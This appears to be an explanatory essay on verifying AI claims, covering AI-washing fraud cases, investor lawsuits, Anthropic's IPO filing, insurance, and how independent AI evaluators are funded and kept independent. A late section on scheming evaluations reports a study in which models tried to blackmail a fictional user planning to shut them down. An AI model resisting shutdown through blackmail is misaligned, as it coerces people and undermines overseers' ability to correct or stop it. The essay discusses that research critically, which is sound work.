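In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, for the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". In his reply, which the SEC (2025) reproduces in its complaint, Saniger gave a success rate of 93% to 97%, but this covered only "the automation piece" and assumed users who fairly represented the entire world. It was a hypothetical rate, not the current one the fund had asked for. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually every order by hand at the time.

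The fund invested $4 million five weeks later, a few days after a second fund invested the same amount. By June 2021, Nate had sold about $34 million more in shares, for a total of about $42 million. That month, an employee told Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

The first fund ran a live test that Saniger had arranged, in which a fund employee successfully bought something through the app. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could quickly complete those investors' later orders.

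Placing an order from a stranger's phone would have been a much better test, because the shop's confirmation email shows when it received the order, and Nate had no control over that email. Saniger had told the second fund that an order took 10 seconds on average, but The Information reported that in 2021 Nate sometimes placed orders hours after the customer tapped the button.

Checking the order log would have been even quicker. If software really handled 95% of orders, the chance that two orders picked at random both needed a person would be one in 400, so finding two such orders would have cast doubt on the claim. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Nate had the figures on an internal dashboard, but Saniger restricted access to it and gave false reasons, such as that the data was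 a trade secret. An investor who asked to watch the dashboard for an hour would have either seen the automation rate or been refused, and a refusal would have been a warning sign.

Investors could also have tested Nate's automation claim by checking its payroll. Suppose Nate handled 20,000 orders a month and a person needed five minutes for each one that the software failed to complete. At 95% automation, people would have had to complete 1,000 orders, which is 83 hours of work a month, or about half of one full-time job. Prosecutors say Nate instead used hundreds of contractors.

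The Information published its story on Nate in June 2022, a year after the company's second funding round closed. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud* quotes the story's finding that workers had handled between 60% and 100% of the 2021 transactions by hand. The story came too late to protect the investors in the earlier rounds, but Nate then failed to raise a third round and shut down in January 2023.

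Saniger has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $250,000 bond, according to *The First Real Test*, a mid-2026 review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The judge in the criminal case set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November. The SEC's civil case moved more slowly because the agency had to serve papers on Saniger in Spain. Earlier AI cases against companies mostly ended in settlements with no admission of guilt, so a verdict here would be the first real test of how far the law on AI washing reaches.

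### Joonko, Kubient and two investment advisers

A live test of the product would not have been enough to check the claims of Joonko, a start-up that sold AI for recruiting diverse job candidates. In June 2024 the SEC charged its founder, Ilit Raz, with raising at least $21 million on false claims about customers, revenue and the number of candidates on the platform. The agency alleged that Raz invented customer testimonials and, when one investor grew suspicious, produced forged contracts and bank statements. The SEC's leadership described the case as "old school fraud using new school buzzwords", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Investors can guard against this kind of fraud by getting bank records from the bank and customers' phone numbers from somewhere other than the founder.

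Kubient, an advertising technology company, claimed in the documents for a public share sale that its KAI software had prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that no data supported the figure. The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Neither the lawyers who drafted the documents nor the auditors stopped the claim from reaching the public, although anyone who had asked for the underlying results would have found none.

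The investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which were selling advice rather than their own shares, were treated much more leniently in their 2024 settlements. Delphia, which said its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", paid $225,000. Global Predictions, which called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000. The SEC also faulted both firms for lacking proper procedures to catch such statements. A client of such a firm can ask which trades the model chose last quarter and compare them with the account statement.

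### Present facts and forecasts

American law forbids materially false statements in connection with the sale of shares in both listed and private companies. A falsehood is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. People who sue for fraud generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

| Statement | Type | How courts usually treat it |
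| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our assistant resolved 62% of calls last quarter" | Fact | Actionable if the log shows 40% |
| "Our assistant will resolve 80% of calls by 2028" | Forecast | Protected if a listed company labels it a forecast and gives meaningful warnings |
| "We are on track for 80%" | Mixed | The forecast may have protection, but a false account of today's progress may not |
| "We are a leader in AI" | Praise, or "puffery" | Too vague to be false |

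An investor who hears that a company is "on track" should ask for the present figure and its trend.

Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) reports that in August a New York judge dismissed a suit against TELUS International, which investors accused of exaggerating its AI. The company did have AI capabilities, and the investors had not identified a specific false product claim. By contrast, a suit against Apple, still at an early stage, alleges that the company promoted a smarter Siri before it had a working version. Internal records should show whether a working version existed at the time of the promotion.

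The SEC's recent targets have been smaller. Whether it brought any AI cases in the first half of 2026 depends on what counts as one. In May it charged Nathan Fuller, a Texas resident, alleging that he raised about $12.3 million from some 150 people, partly by promising to trade with AI bots, but it described the case as a crypto fraud (SEC, 2026). In the August case against GenesisAI, the agency alleged that the start-up's waiting list of customers did not exist. The former chief executive agreed to give up $50,000 plus interest and pay a $50,000 penalty, according to Legal 500. Large listed companies mostly face private lawsuits rather than SEC cases.

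### What class actions have achieved

In a class action, a few shareholders sue on behalf of everyone who bought at the allegedly inflated price. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts seven AI-related suits in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Another tracker, The D&O Diary, had counted 24 by the end of September. Many of the newer suits concern spending on data centres rather than whether an AI product works.

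AI suits made up 13% of the main category of filings in the first half of 2026, but 73% of the loss in market value that Cornerstone measures, or $385 billion. This is the fall in the companies' share value when the alleged truth came out. It includes the effect of any other bad news that day, and no court has found that the companies owe it. In April 2026 Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered weapons detectors, sought court approval for a $15 million settlement, which gives a more realistic idea of what shareholders recover.

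Few investor suits over AI claims have settled so far. *Securities Class Actions In 2026* (Velikova and Starykh, 2026) counts 65 AI cases since 2022, of which four have settled and 16 have been dismissed by judges or plaintiffs. That is an 80% dismissal rate among finished cases, compared with 58% for all standard securities suits that finished in the first half of 2026. The gap probably overstates how weak the AI cases are, because they are recent and dismissals tend to come sooner than settlements. The median case takes about a year and a half to reach dismissal, while those that settled this year had taken 3.7 years.

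The dismissal of an investor lawsuit doesn't show that the company told the truth. In March 2026 a federal court in Maryland dismissed investors' claims against iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software, and barred them from refiling. Walter (2026) reports in *How A Founder's AI Pitch Deck Can Become A Crime Scene* that on 17 April prosecutors in New York unsealed a ten-count indictment of the company's chief executive and chief financial officer. The charges are unproven, but prosecutors can subpoena a company's internal documents before bringing charges, whereas shareholders normally have to plead specific facts before they can demand them.

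### What a prospectus adds

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which includes the prospectus for buyers. Buyers who lose money because of a false statement in this filing can sue the company without proving intent. The legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover a first public sale. This helps explain why, in an older suit against the software company C3.ai, a court threw out the fraud claims but not a narrow claim tied to its share sale documents.

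Anthropic (2026) submitted a draft S-1 confidentially on 1 June. The public version appeared on 26 October, and 93 of its 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Between those dates, SEC staff could ask for clearer or fuller disclosure, but they don't test models or certify that a safety claim is true.

Outsiders can use the filing to repeat the third due diligence check. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic's commitment to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is running in December 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. At that rate, payments to this one supplier would equal more than half of third-quarter revenue. A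 company that signs such a contract clearly expects heavy use of its models, but the contract is no evidence of how well they work.

The accounts also show why Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is misleading. About $72 billion of it reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Thezvi uses a simpler check, subtracting the $131.7 billion that the company held in cash and short-term investments in June from the $141.1 billion it had raised. By that measure, it had used up about $9.4 billion since its founding.

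Lawyers list every danger they can think of in the risk pages because a warning is a defence in court, so readers learn little from the length of the list. They can learn more by checking whether each event described with "could" has already happened. American courts have let investors sue over warnings that presented a past event as a mere possibility. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns that its safeguards may be out of date or that someone may disable them by accident. Anthropic also describes a case from September 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool to try to break into about 30 targets. Readers can compare both passages with the system cards from the same period and look for failures that appear in only one place.

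Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. The objection is fair, since securities law requires a company to disclose harm to others only if it could also hurt shareholders. But a prospectus is credible because buyers can sue if it is misleading. A public version would be no more credible than a system card unless someone had a similar right to sue.

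### Votes and shareholder proposals

Before Anthropic filed its S-1, analysts at PitchBook (2026) listed founder control of the company as an open question. The S-1 settled the question by disclosing that a single share, held jointly by the founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. A separate trust elects a majority of the directors, but thezvi concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

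Shareholder proposals, which are resolutions that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting, therefore have little power. If every other shareholder backed a proposal for an outside audit of Anthropic's safety claims, it would still fail by 49.9% to 50.1%. Such votes are usually advisory, but a large minority can embarrass managers into acting. At Apple's 2024 meeting, a union federation's request for a report on the company's use of AI lost with about 37% support. An investor who wants evidence from a founder-controlled company will do better to ask for it before buying shares.

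### What insurers ask for and exclude

An insurer loses money when it believes a false claim, and unlike a shareholder, it gains nothing if others believe the claim too. Suppose a company's AI reads a million invoices a year, and the company wants insurance against mistakes that cost its customers $200 each. The company claims the AI makes one mistake per 1,000 invoices, so the insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year and charges $300,000. If the true rate is five per 1,000, the insurer pays $1 million and loses $700,000.

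An underwriter, who sets the price of a policy, has good reason to ask for test results on the customer's own kind of documents, the log of past errors, and a description of which outputs a person reviews. By the rule of three, 3,000 invoices without an error would support a claimed rate of at most one error per 1,000, with about 95% confidence. Staff could check that many in a few weeks. The underwriter will also want to know which outside model the product runs on, because one faulty update could affect hundreds of policyholders at once. If a company lies on its application, the insurer can usually cancel the policy.

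Many insurers would rather exclude AI than investigate it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which extends to what a company says about its AI. Directors' insurance normally pays to defend shareholder suits until a court finds deliberate fraud, but a company with this exclusion could have to pay for an AI-washing case itself. Buyers and investors can ask a supplier for the exclusions page of its policy as well as its insurance certificate.

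Insurance works much less well for catastrophes. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the average cost is $100 million a year, which a large developer could afford. But the insurer would need $100 billion ready in the year it happened, and nobody has the loss records to tell one in 1,000 from one in 100. CBS News reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, has enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. So if a developer has no such policy, that doesn't show that experts examined its safety claims and rejected them.

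### Do markets punish false claims?

People who lose money on a lie may check more carefully next time and refuse to fund the liar, and some evidence supports this. Nate could not raise more money after the press report. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, have a direct reason to expose exaggeration. Oddity Tech faced a lawsuit after a short seller's report described its AI as little more than a questionnaire.

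Cornerstone also found that the typical share price drop in suits filed in early 2026 was 23%, a 14-year high. Lawyers rarely sue unless the price has fallen, so the figure may overstate how severely investors punish false claims. It also doesn't measure how many false claims never came to light.

Investors also have a reason not to check AI claims too closely once they own shares. Suppose a fund pays $4 million for 10% of a start-up, and a year later new investors value the company at $150 million. The fund's stake is now worth $15 million (ignoring the new shares), and if it sells half, it gets $7.5 million whether or not the software works. If it had demanded the software's logs and found that people were doing the work credited to AI, it would probably have lost its $4 million. Selling the shares after learning this could be fraud, so the fund has an incentive not to ask for the logs.

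Nothing in the SEC's complaint suggests that Nate's investors reasoned this way. The fund that had asked about the failure rate invested another $5.4 million in the second round and lost all of it. Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to a new investor in June 2021, before they lost their value.

The prices investors pay for shares in private companies can also be poor evidence that anyone has checked the companies' technology. In September 2026 prosecutors charged two former chief executives of Linqto over an alleged $450 million scheme. More than 13,000 people had used the platform to buy stakes in companies expected to go public. CNA's *US charges two former Linqto CEOs over $450 million 'pre-IPO' fraud scheme* reports the allegation that one of them, William Sarris, exploited buyers' difficulty in valuing companies such as Anthropic, with markups that sometimes exceeded 200%, or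 more than $30 for a $10 share. Sarris denies the charges, while the other executive has pleaded guilty. The case concerns share prices rather than AI claims.

A public listing makes prices easier to see, and it may push a developer to be more or less careful about safety. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats misbehaving AI agents as an investment risk that can lead to lawsuits, slower sales and lost trust among business customers. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes the opposite pressure. If OpenAI released a stronger model first, analysts might judge Anthropic too slow, even if it had good reason to delay its own model. Shareholders would see the lost sales in the next quarterly results but might never learn what the delay had prevented.

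## Who pays the checkers and who settles disputes

Insurers lose money when they believe a false claim about an AI system, but evaluators usually collect the same fee whether or not they catch it. If the developer chose the evaluator, a mild report may also help the evaluator win the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that independent evaluation needs "a viable business model". Most of the possible models already exist in other industries.

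### Four ways to pay for a check

| Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who can end the arrangement | Who controls the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | The developer | The developer, by not renewing | Depends on the contract, which may let the developer approve publication |
| Donors | The checker picks its subjects but needs the developer's consent for access | Donors can stop the money, developers the access | The checker, apart from agreed redactions |
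| A levy on the industry | The fund's administrator | The administrator, under published rules | The fund's rules |
| The state | Officials | The government of the day | The state, which can keep them secret |

Direct payment is the easiest to arrange and has the worst record. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues describe how investors relied on ratings that hid the risk of bad mortgages.

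A checker funded by donations doesn't need to charge the developer a fee, but still needs the developer's permission for access. Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropic funding too small and unpredictable to support a whole profession.

A levy lets companies fund their checkers without choosing them. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and the government decides which medicines to approve. Listed companies pay a compulsory fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. But they still choose and pay the auditors themselves, so corporate accounting, the model Brundage and colleagues favour for AI, keeps much of the conflict of interest.

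Some arrangements mix these types. Britain's financial regulator can choose an outside reviewer for a firm and order the firm to pay for the review. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company to add more.

### The Gujarat trial

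The best evidence that these differences matter comes from factories in India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant hires and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists the safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running.

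The safeguards didn't work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers changed how 233 of 473 plants were audited for two years and left the other 240 alone. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

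Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the pollution limit 29% of the time. Many of their false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than very low ones. Under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from a truthful report.

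Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared each firm's work under one system with its work under the other. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The trial can't show which change had the largest effect, because the plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor if there were no re-checks, and an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random.

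Laws that rely on licensing and rotating auditors may not prevent false reports, since Gujarat did both when 29% of its compliance reports were false. Illinois forbids developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the result but lets them choose the auditor, who may still want to please the developer to win next year's contract.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but they cite similar evidence from finance. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

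Re-checking should be easier for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second evaluator to test, while pollution changes from day to day. But honest evaluators who use different settings often get different scores, so a scheme that paid them for agreeing could penalize whoever ran the better test.

The small number of evaluations is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an evaluator does ten a year and softens the findings of three. If each evaluation has a 20% chance of being re-checked, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of those three will be. Re-checking half of all evaluations would cut that to about 13%, but it would occupy many of the few people able to do the work.

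Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity. AI developers can usually refuse or shorten an outside evaluation, so assigning evaluators at random would achieve little until a law guaranteed them access.

METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access, so a central fund would not remove its main conflict of interest. The nearest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be a right of access that a developer couldn't withdraw after a critical report.

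### Accenture, METR and the letter on independence

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has another reason to keep Anthropic happy, because the two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help large firms adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI days earlier. According to NPR, the press releases about the evaluation work did not address the potential conflict of interest.

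Accenture's consultants would have a harder time selling Claude if Accenture's evaluators found something alarming in it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing Enron's books. American law has since barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

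The September letter on independence, signed by researchers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, sets three minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times. Frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or give it any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition because of its joint business group and 30,000 trained staff.

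Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet the financial part more easily than a small nonprofit because it has many other clients. But a firm that passes this test because it doesn't need the company's business to survive can still have a lot to lose from a bad report.

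METR does better on the letter's conditions, but has ties that the conditions don't clearly cover. It disclosed in one report that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address the personal relationships.

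METR's published work is some evidence that it does not write only to please Anthropic. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review can't show what METR left unsaid elsewhere, and METR has admitted that worry about future invitations influenced some of its drafting on the Hugging Face attack.

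### Who controls what the public reads

A checker with no financial ties can still mislead the public if the developer edits its report. In September Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential material, not approve whole reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions.

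Ten days later Anthropic gave METR better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, including SecureBio | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| 3, METR | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Similar to tier 2 |

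In the upper two tiers, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Six METR employees work under these terms, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

Anthropic starts new evaluators on the bottom tier, which is understandable because it doesn't yet know how well they keep secrets. But this gives the evaluators with the fewest ties to Anthropic the least freedom to criticise it. Readers should check which terms applied to each report, especially SecureBio's. Developers can't remove unfavourable results from SecureBio's usual model testing, but the review it did for Anthropic of a chapter on chemical and biological weapons falls under tier 1.

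Even under the best terms, nobody can rule on a disputed redaction. In November METR published a separate study which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged heavy redactions that make METR's work harder for others to check. McCandlish argued that publishing the missing details would help competitors speed up too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He may well be right, but only Anthropic and METR have seen enough to judge.

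### How a licensed verification system would work

Several American laws and bills provide for independent verification organisations, which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, arguing that it would create a market for such checks and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. If developers chose their own checkers, a market alone could fail as the credit rating agencies did. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more elaborate system to prevent this, which would work roughly as follows.

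1. Lawmakers decide which uses of AI need an outside check. A supervising body designates organisations for particular kinds of work, so a specialist in classroom software can't automatically test hacking ability.
2. Companies pay compulsory fees in advance into a pooled fund, on a sliding scale. A publicly accountable body approves the fund's budget.
3. Evaluators bid for each job by submitting a written plan, and a committee picks one. The company can object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.
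4. If the company refuses a request for evidence, it proposes an alternative. An arbitrator then decides, and both sides have to accept the ruling.
5. The company and the supervising body receive the full report. Other parties see the parts they need, and the public gets a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.
6. The company can correct faults and have them retested. If it disputes a finding, a second group of evaluators reviews it, with money from a reserve that neither the company nor the original evaluator can block.
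7. The supervising body re-examines a random selection of finished evaluations, along with the most important ones and any that attract credible complaints.

The proposal's central payment, assigned evaluators and random re-checks resemble the Gujarat trial's design, but it differs on accuracy pay. Evaluators would earn their fee by following the approved plan with qualified staff, and would get nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. That makes sense while many AI tests have no agreed correct answer, though it gives evaluators less reason to look beyond the plan.

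The most useful rule may be to accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company that withheld its logs would get that conclusion instead of a pass. The rule also limits the damage from slow arbitration. Leading developers release a model about every two months, so a six-week dispute would take up most of the time between releases. With a deadline of, say, five working days, the evaluator could report which evidence was missing and continue.

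Koivula and Tlaie propose a simpler, voluntary version in which each developer pays 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund that picks and pays the evaluators. In 2025 they estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company. Five companies paying $50 million each would raise $250 million a year, while Anthropic and Accenture alone expect to spend at least $400 million a year on their arrangement. The fund would probably need a higher rate to replace developers' direct payments to evaluators. Because it is voluntary, a company that disliked the results could also leave.

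Licensing also doesn't help researchers who test products without an agreement. In 2024 more than 200 of them signed a letter asking AI companies for a legal "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue people who test responsibly. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that they complained that broad rules against misuse were deterring legitimate auditors. Such a promise would place little burden on companies and would protect people outside the small group of invited evaluators.

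### Do evaluators think too much alike?

A pooled fund can choose only from existing evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite an analysis from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, which found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. Many of them share professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. Assigning evaluators at random wouldn't correct for a blind spot if all of them had it.

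Shared beliefs don't always favour the developer. People who fear that AI could escape human control may judge Anthropic's claims about that risk more harshly than an outsider would, as METR's review suggests. They may also spend less time on risks they find less interesting. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

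Recruiting more widely would help, though newcomers need training and experience before they can do the hardest work. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the fund for new entrants and test evaluators' skills with planted cases that look like ordinary work. These tests would be more likely than a disclosure form to reveal an evaluator whose beliefs regularly distorted its judgment.

### When the tests themselves are weak

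A well-funded, independent evaluation is still unreliable if its method is bad. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute found that many tests for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its makers don't want, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic study in which models tried to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut them down. Most coverage didn't explain that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail.

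Sacks accused such researchers of designing tests "to grab headlines". Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended a deliberately extreme demonstration as a way to teach people what the risks look like. Both can be true of the same experiment. A demonstration that a model can blackmail someone is useful to its developer, but a regulator can't learn from it how often the model would do so in an office.

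Licensing could make a weak test look stronger than it is by giving it official approval. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as testing methods improve, and make evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. Much useful checking doesn't depend on those methods. For example, an auditor can tell from a company's records alone whether it carried out the safety reviews it promised.

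### Whose risks get checked

Developers can also shape the system by defining which dangers count. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. An AI tool that wrongly rejected 10,000 job applicants would fall far below that threshold, although those applicants might reasonably want someone to have checked it.

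There is a case for checking for catastrophic risks first. An employer can test hiring software on its own past applications, but no customer can safely find out whether a model would help make a biological weapon. Evaluators are also scarce, so those examining hiring tools have less time for other checks.

The employer may still lack the information it needs. When Michigan's auditor general examined the state's unemployment agency, the agency relied on an outside software developer for its data and failed to supply complete and credible records in time. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share information with people who evaluate products built on their models. That would help with everyday harms without asking the same small group of evaluators to do everything.

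### When approval becomes a legal shield

Connecticut's pilot programme, created by a May 2026 law, lets companies that pass verification use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it means they are buying potential legal evidence as well as verification.

Suppose a developer faces a $100 million claim and believes that a verifier's approval would lower its chance of losing from 50% to 30%. The approval is worth $20 million to the developer, whether the verifier spent a month or a day on the check. A developer that can choose its verifier therefore has a strong incentive to pick an undemanding one. A superficial check would be worth much less if an independent fund assigned the verifier and the court could read the full report. Legal credit for verification is therefore safest where the developer has no say in who does it.

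Verifiers may need some protection from lawsuits themselves. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff couldn't survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar accident, and might refuse the work if it had to risk one. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have protected licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection is broad, since it would appear to cover careless errors, such as testing the wrong version of a model, as well as honest mistakes.

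### Who answers for a wrong verdict

Anthropic said in its announcement of the Accenture deal that "The safety of our models remains our responsibility." Kalkar and colleagues similarly treat an evaluator's findings as evidence for regulators and courts to weigh, not as verdicts. In practice, who is responsible depends on what went wrong.

Suppose a verifier approves version 3 of a program that summarises patients' records, on condition that a doctor checks every summary. The supplier then sells version 4 as "independently verified", and a hospital drops the doctor's check to save time. If a patient comes to harm, the supplier is responsible for advertising an approval it didn't have, and the hospital for ignoring the condition. The verifier did nothing wrong, provided its report clearly named the version and the condition.

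Even if nobody had changed the program or dropped the check, a severe error wouldn't prove that the verifier had been careless. A test that finds no severe errors in 3,000 summaries supports a rate below one in 1,000, so a hospital that produces 100,000 summaries a year could see dozens of severe errors even if the report was right. The supplier would still be responsible for its product, and the hospital for deciding that such a rate was acceptable.

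The verifier is at fault if it skipped a test it had promised or signed a conclusion that its evidence didn't support. Under the proposal from Kalkar and colleagues, it would have to redo the work at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures could cost it its designation. Neither penalty compensates the patient. Under the immunity in the federal draft, the patient could probably sue only the supplier or the hospital, unless the verifier had acted wilfully. Only the supervising body could then punish the verifier's ordinary carelessness, so its random re-checks would have to be frequent enough to find it.
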